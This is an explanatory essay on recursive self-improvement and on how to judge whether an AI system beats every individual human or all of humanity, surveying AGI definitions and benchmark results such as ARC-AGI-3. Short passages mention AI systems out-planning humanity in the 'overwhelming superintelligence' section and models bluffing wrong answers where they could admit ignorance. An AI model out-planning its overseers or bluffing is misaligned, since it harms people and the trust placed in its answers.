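# Recursive self-improvement, tests of individual humans, and collective human capability

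## What the claim says, and how both halves can be true

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help produce better AI systems, which are then better at producing the next ones. People who expect this process to go far often describe its result as a machine smarter than the smartest human. Such a machine could in principle beat every individual human on every test and still do less than humanity does together. Humans do most of their difficult work in groups, and research fields, companies and whole economies achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone.

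Both halves can be true, even though humanity consists of individuals and the system has beaten them all. A small table of invented scores shows how. It is much harder to tell whether any real system is in that position or soon will be.

### Good's machine and its yardstick

The comparison with a person goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opens *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013),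 a long analysis of the idea, with this passage, and takes the key open issue to be how large the returns are when intelligence is reinvested in this way.

Good's definition compares the machine with individual people ("any man however clever"), so a machine could satisfy it without matching a laboratory or a firm. Whether such a machine would lead to an intelligence explosion is a separate question.

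Most later writers also compared machines with a single human, whether average or exceptional. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) describes the hypothesis in its usual form as a claim about machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who considers a machine as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use "artificial general intelligence" for a system at roughly the level of one median human, but reserve "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. People who announce superintelligence can therefore mean very different things by it.

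The two claims use different standards. A system meets the individual standard if it scores higher on every test than the best single human on that test. It meets the collective standard if it does more than a large, well-coordinated group of humans can, up to all of humanity. The collective standard has no definite meaning unless it specifies the group's size, how long the group has and which tools it can use.

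### What makes self-improvement recursive

Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" refers to an AI designed to improve itself recursively by understanding and modifying its own workings. Its builders would only need to develop it far enough to take over part of its own design, and each improvement might then make it a better designer. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes seed AI, which expands a system's capacity to improve, from ordinary optimisation, which only raises its performance on a task.

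In the purest case of RSI, a single program rewrites its own code. In current practice, people and models work together on a successor that is a different model. Definitions of RSI differ over how much of that work the AI must do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, reserves the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all AI research and development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* sets a similar bar, requiring a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote in mid-2026, "We are not there yet." The broader definition given at the start requires only that AI systems help and that the help compounds. Under that definition, RSI comes in degrees and may already be under way, so a claim that it "has begun" has to be read with the writer's definition in mind.

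Giving a system more hardware is not recursive self-improvement on any sensible definition. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, excludes it because he requires that a system get "better at getting better". More memory or a faster processor will improve the performance of almost any program, but will not make the program better at improving itself. A program that engineered a faster kind of memory would count as recursively self-improving.

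He also describes running an optimising compiler, which rewrites programs to run faster, on its own source code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second pass 3%. After a few more passes, the gain is zero. The compiler has literally improved itself, but it stops improving because a faster compiler still makes only the same kinds of optimisations.

Retrying an answer also falls short. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises its own answer and then revises it. Zhang and colleagues report that the gains level off after a few rounds, and that models with no outside signal of correctness often make their reasoning worse when they revise it. Revising an answer also doesn't change the model that will write the next one. Zhang and colleagues class virtually all current self-improving language models as weak self-improvers for this sort of reason. Their test is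 whether the mechanism that produces the improvements has itself improved, and it is a good test to apply to any announcement.

But their conclusion is about systems that work on themselves, so it doesn't settle what happens when human researchers use each model to build the next. Yampolskiy classifies such mixed teams as "indirect" recursive improvement, with some hesitation because the humans don't change.

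### A thing no single person can make

Individual capability is what one person can do with a given amount of time and set of tools. Collective capability is what a group can do, also with a given amount of time and set of tools. The difference is small for many tasks but enormous for producing the processor in a recent phone.

Chipmakers print the finest features of such processors with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to build. According to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* (2026), each machine contains over 100,000 components, and ASML's supply chain includes more than 5,000 companies. An American public-private partnership began developing the technology in earnest in 1997, but the technology did not succeed commercially until 2018. By some estimates, the industry had spent over $20 billion on it by 2014, with no guarantee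 of a return.

Even a brilliant engineer who had mastered every trade involved would still need mirrors like those from the optics firm Zeiss, lasers like those from Trumpf, and a working factory in which to find out why the machine keeps breaking down. ASML had the chipmaker TSMC for the factory work, and their engineers worked so closely that a TSMC director described them as "one team". Her career would also be too short, because the work took thousands of people a couple of decades, and it started from optics, chemistry and precision mechanics developed by earlier generations. This is an example of cumulative culture, in which knowledge and technique build up over generations beyond what one person could invent in a lifetime.

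Some of the inheritance is not written down. An ASML engineer once told the founder of a Chinese competitor that his company could not replicate the machines even with the blueprints. The engineer had an interest in saying so, but Chinese competitors have also hired former ASML staff, and Works in Progress finds no sign that this has narrowed the gap. A lack of suppliers could explain part of the failure. The failure is also what one would expect if much of the know-how were tacit knowledge, which people and organisations use but have not written down, and if a good share of it belonged to teams and their working relationships, so that no single recruit could take it to a competitor.

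### Winning every test and losing to the group

In the table, Ana, Ben and Chloe each sit three ordinary tests and then attempt a fourth task that only a group can do. An AI system attempts all four. In the last row, the three people work together, and whoever is best at each ordinary test does it.

| | Arithmetic | Drafting | Chemistry | Group task |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 90 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
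| Ben | 50 | 90 | 55 | 0 |
| Chloe | 45 | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| Best single person | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| AI system | 95 | 95 | 95 | 5 |
| All three together | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 |

The AI system scores higher than every individual in every column, including the group task, where its 5 is poor but still higher than each individual's 0. It therefore fully meets the individual standard, but it scores 75 points below the three people together.

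The row for the best single person doesn't describe any real person, since Ana is weak at chemistry and Chloe at arithmetic. To meet the individual standard, the system had to beat whoever was best in each column, which is much harder than beating any one of the three in every column. The standard therefore already allows for the fact that people specialise, which is the natural defence of the human side. Any advantage the group still has must come from cooperation on a single task, from more working time than one person has, or from what earlier workers accumulated.

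In symbols, let *a*(*t*) be the AI system's score on task *t*, *m*(*t*) the score of the best single person on that task, and *G*(*t*) the score of the group. Then:

- the individual standard requires *a*(*t*) > *m*(*t*) on every task;
- the collective standard requires *a*(*t*) > *G*(*t*) on every task in its scope;
- the group's advantage over its best member is *G*(*t*) − *m*(*t*).

In the table, that advantage is 0 on the ordinary tests and 80 on the group task. A system can pass the individual standard and fail the collective one whenever, on some task, the advantage is positive and the system scores between *m*(*t*) and *G*(*t*). On the group task, the AI system scores 5, which is between 0 and 80.

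The reverse can't happen on the same tasks if the group defers to its best member whenever that works better, though real committees don't always do this. Genewein and colleagues build this condition into their definition by crediting humans with the best they could hypothetically achieve, whether through one individual or a group of the ideal size.

Adding tasks such as building lithography machines and running hospitals to the list of tests would not fix the individual standard. The longer list would still compare the system with one person working alone, who would score close to zero on tasks of that size.

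A better objection is that a group task can be broken into pieces, each with its own test, and a system that beats the best human on every test could match the group by doing the pieces one after another. Sometimes it can, and then the group's lead on that task disappears. But this fails when there are too many pieces for one worker to finish in the time allowed, when fitting the pieces together is hard work that none of the tests measured, or when some pieces depend on tacit knowledge that nobody knows how to test. The table doesn't show how many real tasks are like that, because I didn't base its last column on a real task, and the 80 could have been 8.

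### Where the disagreement lies

Some people think that a system which had passed the individual standard would soon pass the collective one. Yudkowsky observes that humans invented agriculture, science and computers but could never use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so its growth should be much faster than ours. AI systems may also work as a group more easily than people do. Genewein and colleagues point out that a computer can copy an AI perfectly, including its memories, and that many copies can share what each has learned far faster than people can through speech and writing. They think it plausible that the culture of such systems would eventually develop much faster than human culture. If so, computing power can supply cooperation, time and accumulated knowledge, and the human lead in them is temporary.

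Others hold that the right benchmark was always collective human capability. On this view, a single AI is small compared with an economy of billions of people, and that economy drives progress in every field, including AI. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. Thorstad adds that good ideas become harder to find as a field uses up its easy ones, which is a reason to doubt that rapid self-improvement would last. Some things can also be learned only by waiting. Even Anthropic, which takes full RSI seriously as a prospect, accepts that more intelligence would not reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

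Neither side needs to dispute the table. They differ over how large the group's advantage is on tasks that matter, and how long it would survive once AI systems were improving one another. Deciding between them, or forecasting when either standard will fall, takes a series of judgements, and the early ones fix what the later ones mean:

1. Does the system beat the best individual on every test, and what does "every" cover?
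2. Which human collective is the rival? How many people, for how long, and with what tools (AI tools among them)?
3. How much does that collective achieve beyond its best member?
4. Is beating any one person enough to start self-improvement, when AI research is itself the work of a collective?
5. Once self-improvement starts, does it speed up or stall?
6. How much AI research do AI systems do now?
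7. Do many copies of one system add up to a rival collective, or to one worker with more hours?
8. When an AI system solves a problem that no human had solved, which of the two standards does the result bear on?

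## Checking whether a system beats every individual human on every test

A panel of experts may one day have to rule on a claim like this. In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI revised their contract so that independent experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Deni Ellis Béchard describes the change in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* and asks how those experts are supposed to decide.

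Judges would have much the same trouble applying the individual standard. They would have to choose which humans to compare with, which tests to use, how much time and which tools each side gets, and whether "the system" is one model or the best of several. Any of these choices can reverse the verdict.

### Which humans, and on how many tasks

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), a paper from Google DeepMind, grades systems by the share of people they outperform. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system the 90th and an "Exceptional" system the 99th. The top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are fluent and literate in English.

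The AI researcher Richard Ngo builds time into the definition. By his definition, a *t*-AGI outperforms the majority of experts at most kinds of mental work when each expert has time *t* for the job. A one-second AGI has to win at things like recognising objects in a picture, a one-hour AGI at exam papers and short articles, and a one-month AGI at projects such as writing an operating system. (His (*t*,*n*)-AGI extends the comparison to groups of *n* people.)

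*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares the system with a well-educated adult. It takes ten areas of ability from the theory behind most clinical intelligence tests, weights each at 10%, and treats a total of 100% as AGI. It scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It defines "superintelligence" as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

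| Yardstick | Which humans | Which tasks | How many of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman general AI (Morris and colleagues) | All of them | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Left open |
| *t*-AGI (Ngo) | Most experts, given time *t* | Cognitive tasks | Most |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten areas of ability | All ten in full |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Top experts | Cognitive tasks | Virtually all |
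| Individual standard | The best person on each test | Any test | Every one |

The individual standard is the strictest of these. Morris and colleagues expect that the pass mark for any of their levels should be very high but probably below 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too. TED-AI allows a few exceptions and accepts a tie. Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not measuring against the combined skills of all educated people. The individual standard comes close to doing that, because it compares the system with the best person on each test. A system could therefore satisfy three or four of these definitions and still fail the individual standard.

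### Time and tools

Whether a system beats a human on a test can depend on the time limit. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours, according to Stanford's 2025 AI Index (cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, 2026). A judge who tested only at two hours would have missed the experts' lead at 32. Those agents are long out of date, and newer ones can work usefully for much longer, so the point at which people overtake agents has probably moved.

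Deciding which tools people may use causes a similar difficulty. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for human baselines that gives people the same instructions, response format and external tools as the AI system. Morris and colleagues would let the choice of tools depend on the task. To decide whether a self-driving car is safe enough, for example, they would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the realistic alternative.

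AI itself is the most awkward tool to allow. A person who may consult the system being tested can submit its answer as her own, so the system could never beat her. People therefore have to take the tests without that system, and probably without others like it. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that better technology and education keep making people more capable, so any threshold based on human performance moves. A verdict needs to give the dates of both the model and the tools people used.

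### "Every conceivable test", taken literally

One mathematical definition does cover every test, or at least every test that a computer could run. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define the intelligence of an agent *π* as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every environment *μ* in *E*.

The score adds up how well the agent does in every computable environment, with simpler environments counting for more. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game of chess, an exam or a guessing game with coins. *E* contains every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward agent *π* can expect to collect in environment *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra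 bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about one in a million.

Nobody can compute this score, because it depends on *K*, which nobody can compute. Finding a short program for an environment shows only that *K* is no larger than that program's length. Proving that it is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter program, including those still running, and Alan Turing showed that no general method can tell which programs will ever stop. There are also infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter accept that a practical test could try the agent on only a finite sample. Later work looked for workable substitutes. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests weights that favour environments a computer can run quickly, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence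 Measure* (2011) tries to estimate the score for real programs.

The score is a weighted total, so an agent could score higher than any human and still lose to people in a great many environments. Even a perfect calculation of the score would therefore not settle whether the agent meets the individual standard. The ranking can also look odd. Legg and Hutter work out that a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would outscore Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because Deep Blue could only play chess. They say that a human's score is hard to know.

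The bar set by individual humans might be quite low. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that people are good at a narrow range of tasks that mattered to their survival and can't see how narrow it is. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but he plays poorly compared with a computer program. The paper also calls Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence infeasible, since no system with finite resources could do well in every computable environment. That objection is weaker here, because a system only has to do better than people, who would also do badly in most of those environments. The larger problem is relevance, because a machine could beat people on nearly every conceivable test by doing better at things nobody cares about.

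So "every" has to mean every test in some narrower set. Genewein and colleagues consider one possible restriction, to tasks that interest people now or will in future. Someone then has to choose the tests, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a claimant who does so can engineer the verdict. A critic who chooses them can likewise ensure that the system fails.

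### Three hundred tests without a loss

Random sampling is the usual protection against a biased choice of tests. Suppose both sides agree on a long list of tests, a judge draws 300 at random, and the system beats the best human on all of them. If the system would lose a fraction *p* of the tests on the list, its chance of winning all 300 is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 0.0099. The judge can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system loses at most about 1% of the tests on the list.

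On a list of 10,000 tests, a 1% upper bound on the share of tests the system loses still allows 100 losses. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight wins, and only running the whole list would bring it to zero. A single loss is enough to disprove the claim that the system wins every test. Morris and colleagues suggest that failures that remain after a thorough search will be too unusual to matter in practice. Often they will be, but even a low failure rate can affect many large jobs. If each job has 100 independent parts and a person would do better on 1% of parts, about 63% of jobs contain at least one part that a person should take over.

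The bound also applies only to the list of tests the judge drew from. Three hundred wins on written questions with an answer key give no bound for repairing a boiler or running a negotiation. The draws must be independent too. If the 300 tests are six levels from each of 50 games, and a system that understands a game wins all six, the judge has closer to 50 independent draws, and the bound rises to about 6%.

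People have to be sampled as well as tests, and this gets less attention. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and would report the percentage of that sample that the system beats. They mention a stronger test, matching the sample's best performer, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of ten randomly chosen people is, on average, at about the 91st percentile of the population. A sample needs about 300 people to have a 95% chance of including anyone from the top 1%. In chess, a judge can test the system against the world champion instead of a sample, but most tasks have no world champion.

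### Hunting for tasks that are easy for people

The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, searches for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI systems can't, rather than sampling from a fixed list. It publishes these tasks as a benchmark and builds a new one when AI catches up. This is an efficient way to test the claim that a system beats every person on every test, since one good counterexample refutes it. But if the search finds no counterexamples, the result can't be used to estimate the percentage of tasks on which the claim fails, as a random sample could.

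The latest version, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is easy. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so trying everything at random lowers the score. At the launch in March 2026, people could solve every game, while frontier AI systems scored below 1%.

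For the individual standard, it is right to compare a system with whoever did best on each task, but on the ARC benchmarks this gives a human score of 100% that no actual person achieved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a study of 458 members of the public, who saw each game once. The benchmark is called "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished each game. On the 25 public games, participants finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, and in one game only 2 of 14 players reached the end. On the first ARC benchmark, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two testers scored 97% and 98% and together solved every task.

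The scoring formula uses a different human baseline. ARC Prize first compared an AI system's actions on each level with those of the second-best human. It then switched to the median among the people who completed the level, because one lucky choice could set an unbeatable record. A system could therefore score 100% by being about as efficient as a typical successful player, even if it took more actions than the best human on every level.

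The forum commenter momom2 complains that this scheme guarantees high human scores and hides superhuman ones. The complaint is partly fair, because ARC Prize caps the score on each level at 115%, which makes a very large lead look much like a small one. But the action counts have no cap, and a judge can read those instead.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November 2026

AI systems caught up in about half a year, but their scores depend heavily on the set-up, the software that passes the game to the model and carries the model's memory from one move to the next. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compress long histories.

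ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both September results for OpenAI's model. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz relays ARC Prize's November figures for the model's successor in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), and reports the score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is from The Decoder.

| When (2026) | System | Set-up | Score |
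|---|---|---|---:|
| March | Frontier models | Standard | below 1% |
| Between March and September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Adapted | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Adapted | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | 79% |

Comparing scores across the two set-ups is misleading. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first came from the adapted set-up and the second from the standard one. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site made this mistake in its own coverage. It also reports that Astra, with its reasoning effort set to "none", scored 96.7% in the adapted set-up, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard one.

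Which set-up is fair depends on the comparison. The standard one treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to win under it. The adapted set-up seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a human player doesn't forget her train of thought after each move. Its features are also general and weren't written for these games, whereas a custom-built set-up can contain much of the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted set-up and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

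Even in the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra didn't meet the individual standard on this benchmark. At maximum effort it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, but on the other 4% it didn't beat the median, let alone the best player. ARC Prize regards the result as a major milestone but says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed and predictable in ways the real world isn't.

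### One system or the best of several

No single model leads on every test, so a judge who takes the highest AI score on each one is assessing a machine that doesn't exist. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got full marks on ARC-AGI-3 but had the highest rate of wrong guessing of four models on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm Artificial Analysis uses that test to measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) put the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

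The denominator of this rate includes only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and a model that knows more has fewer of those. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses on 60% of the rest makes 6 errors, the same number as a model that knows 40 and guesses on 10% of the rest. Neither rate shows how the models compare with people. That comparison would require asking specialists the same questions and counting how often they bluff.

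A company could combine several models behind one interface and call the result a system. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole product, including its tools and any other AI systems it can call, because outsiders often can't separate the parts. That seems reasonable as long as the same combination, with the same settings, takes every test. Humans have an advantage here, since the individual standard allows a different person to represent them on each test.

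### Full marks and leaked answers

A test stops being informative when scores approach the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. If the best human also gets everything right, the system can at best tie, but the individual standard requires a win. The judge must then either accept ties or measure something that still leaves room to do better, such as speed or the number of actions.

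Humanity's Last Exam was designed to be hard enough to leave room for higher scores. *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) explains that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions, and that the organisers rejected any question a leading model could already answer. Scores were therefore low when the exam was released in early 2025, with OpenAI's o1 at 8%. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%. Newer models have since replaced it, so that figure shows the early pace of improvement but doesn't indicate scores at the end of the year.

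Whether a system beats every human on the exam can also depend on whether the whole exam or each question counts as one test. The questions range from the bones of hummingbirds to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew, and 41% of them are mathematics. If the whole exam is one test, almost anyone would do badly on it, and a system with a modest score could beat the best human. If each question is a separate test, the best human on each is a specialist who knows the answer, so the system would have to get every question right just to tie.

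A system can also score highly because it has trained on similar problems. ARC Prize keeps its official test puzzles private, but its *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives evidence that models had trained heavily on similar ones. While solving a puzzle from an earlier ARC benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by the number codes that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. A developer can train a model this way without stealing any answers, by generating millions of puzzles of the same type, keeping the solutions that a checker approves, and training on those. The model then has practice that no human test-taker had, and its score overstates how well it would handle an unfamiliar problem.

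### Where people were still ahead

No system literally met the individual standard in late 2026, because humans still led on some tests. They had a small lead on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle set from 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to Mowshowitz's November report, and at least two untrained members of the public had solved each puzzle, including the roughly one in 25 that the model missed. Ordinary people would still score lower than the model overall, since *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a 62% success rate for individual human attempts. That paper, from July 2026, also lists ARC-AGI-2 among the more durable human advantages because frontier systems had scored under 5% in 2025, but by November the advantage had nearly gone.

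A system's weakest abilities suggest where else it may lose to people. In the assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Its overall score of 57% hides this unevenness, and the zero alone would make it fail the individual standard. A more recent study, *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), found a similar order of strengths across the systems it tested. Language and factual knowledge were near the top, while planning and object permanence (understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were near the bottom. These weaknesses are relative to the same systems' other abilities, and the models are no longer the newest, so the results suggest which abilities to test but don't prove that people would do better at them.

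A test of learning from equal amounts of experience might also favour people. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that when models are limited to as many words as a child encounters, even those built for the purpose rarely match models trained on large amounts of data. Most tests ignore this difference because they measure what a candidate can do at the time of the test, not how much experience it needed to learn.

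The widest gap between AI and humans is in physical skill. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Morris, Hendrycks and the AI Futures Project all leave physical skill out of their definitions, so this gap wouldn't count under them. If "every test" includes clearing a table in an unfamiliar kitchen, most adults can still outperform robots.

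## Choosing what counts as collective human capability

The collective standard needs a human group for the system to beat. The groups in published proposals range from a panel of experts to everyone alive, and the proposals also differ over how much time the group gets and whether it may use today's tools.

### Bostrom's baselines and the crossover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a graph of a machine's capability over time and marked several levels on it. The lowest, the human baseline, is what a representative adult can do with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. A machine reaches the civilisation baseline when it alone is as capable as all of human civilisation. "Strong superintelligence" is higher still. Because the human baseline describes a typical adult, a machine could pass it long before it met the individual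 standard.

Bostrom also described a crossover point, after which a machine's further improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions" rather than by people's work on it. A machine passes the crossover when it contributes more to its own progress than everyone else does, whether or not it outperforms any particular group. Bostrom expects each improvement after that point to help produce the next.

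Ordinary companies are a long way from that point, even when they use their own products. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, uses Google as an example. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time on searches. The company saves 0.05% of that working time, so the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times faster. The feedback would become noticeable only if Google's products did a large part of its employees' work.

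On Bostrom's graph the crossover comes between the human and civilisation baselines, but that order depends on how much outside help the machine gets. If the help equals the work of 2,000 researchers, the machine passes the crossover when it contributes more than they do, which is far below the civilisation baseline. If the whole world is helping, the machine has to match the whole world's contribution to reach the crossover. And if the outside researchers get better tools, the crossover moves up, whereas Bostrom's baselines stay at their 2014 levels. A machine could then reach strong superintelligence before the crossover, because people were still improving it faster than it improved itself. Evidence that an AI system does most of the work on its successor therefore doesn't show that it meets the collective standard.

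### From one person-year to eight billion

Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. In his (*t*,*n*)-AGI notation, *t* is the time and *n* is the number of people, so this is a system that beats all of humanity working together for a year. He stops at a year because he thinks people can almost always split a longer project into parts that don't require anyone to understand the whole.

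A judge who can vary both the number of people and the time they have can give a partial verdict. For example, a system might beat any 100 people who have a day but lose to one person who has a year. Ngo deliberately leaves out a third number, the amount of computing power the system may use, because he expects that a system able to do a task at all will nearly always manage it with a tiny share of the world's computing power. That may well be right for one task, but the assumption is much less safe for a system that has to match eight billion people doing different things at once.

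Genewein and colleagues want their "artificial general superintelligence" (ASI) to beat a smaller group with more time. The group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, with the technology and accumulated culture (such as textbooks) of 2010. They compare this group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must beat such groups reliably and should finish in perhaps a tenth of the time.

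If the group has 30,000 experts who each work for 10 years, it puts in 300,000 person-years, which is a plausible size for a very large technical project. If ASML's lithography machines had taken 5,000 people 20 years, the total would be 100,000 person-years. Ngo's group puts in eight billion person-years, about 27,000 times as much as the experts.

That ratio exaggerates the difference on any one problem, since most of the eight billion couldn't help with, for example, a flaw in a fusion reactor. If one person in a thousand could help, Ngo's group would supply eight million useful person-years, or 27 times as much as the experts. The experts could even do better on some problems, because in ten years they can run ten year-long experiments in a row and use the results of each to design the next, while eight billion people with one year can run many such experiments at once but only one round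 of them. So a system could beat all of humanity over one year and still fail to match 30,000 experts over ten, especially if the system has to finish within a year.

### What "well-coordinated" adds

The same people can also produce more or less depending on how they are organized. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of how workers form firms, includes twelve specialists who each have one of two skills. Together they produce 59.5 units if each firm hires only one kind of specialist, 165.3 in two mixed firms of six, and 158.9 in one mixed firm of twelve. These figures come from a model, not measurements of real firms, but they show how much a judge can raise or lower the standard without changing who is in the group. Genewein and colleagues set the standard as high as possible by assuming good coordination. Real research fields duplicate work and keep results from one another,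 so a system could overtake every existing field and still fall short of a well-coordinated one.

*Organizing Intelligence* also distinguishes two kinds of AI that people tend to conflate. A "supercompetent" AI exceeds every human at both of the model's tasks but doesn't coordinate well enough to get increasing returns from larger teams. A "supercooperative" AI does coordinate that well but doesn't exceed the best human at every task. The paper uses "ASI" for a system that meets both standards. This ASI is better than each individual human at the tasks and at coordinating, but the definition doesn't require it to outperform any group. Genewein and colleagues also use the abbreviation "ASI", but for a system that has to meet a different test.

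A judge could instead turn the comparison into a statistical test, as *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes. At the top level of its scale, an AI agent must beat "expert ensembles" in every family of tasks, with both sides under the same limits on infrastructure and price. The agent's lead in each family has to reach a set number of standard errors, for example two, which corresponds to roughly 95% confidence. (The agent must also show sustained self-improvement.)

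The great merit of this test is that somebody could carry it out. But the number of standard errors measures how sure the judge can be that the agent leads, not the size of the lead. If the experts average 80.0 and the agent 80.4, with a standard error of 0.2 on the difference, the agent passes. The word "ensemble" also doesn't specify how many experts to include. A judge may even replace the experts with the best automated system available, in which case the agent has only beaten another machine and the result no longer concerns human capability.

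### Humanity as an opponent

Raymond Arnold, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, coined the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system that is overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole. He thinks such a system could out-plan humanity, and that any small mismatch between its goals and ours would have extreme results. He made the name clumsy on purpose because he expects people to keep using "superintelligence" for weaker systems and thinks trying to stop them is a waste of effort.

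The proposals so far, with the stricter alternative that Genewein and colleagues also consider, compare as follows.

| Standard | Human side | Time | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilisation baseline (Bostrom) | All of civilisation | Not stated | As of 2014 |
| (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI (Ngo) | Everyone | One year | Not stated |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of experts | Ten years | As of 2010 |
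| "Human obsolescence" (Genewein and colleagues) | A large group working with the system | Not stated | Include the system itself |
| Top level of *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | Expert ensembles | Same limits as the agent | Same limits as the agent |
| Overwhelming superintelligence (Arnold) | Humanity as a whole | Not stated | Not stated |

Most of the gaps are in the columns for time and tools. Choosing the tools is harder than choosing the time, because the tools now include AI.

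### Fixing a date, or letting the bar rise

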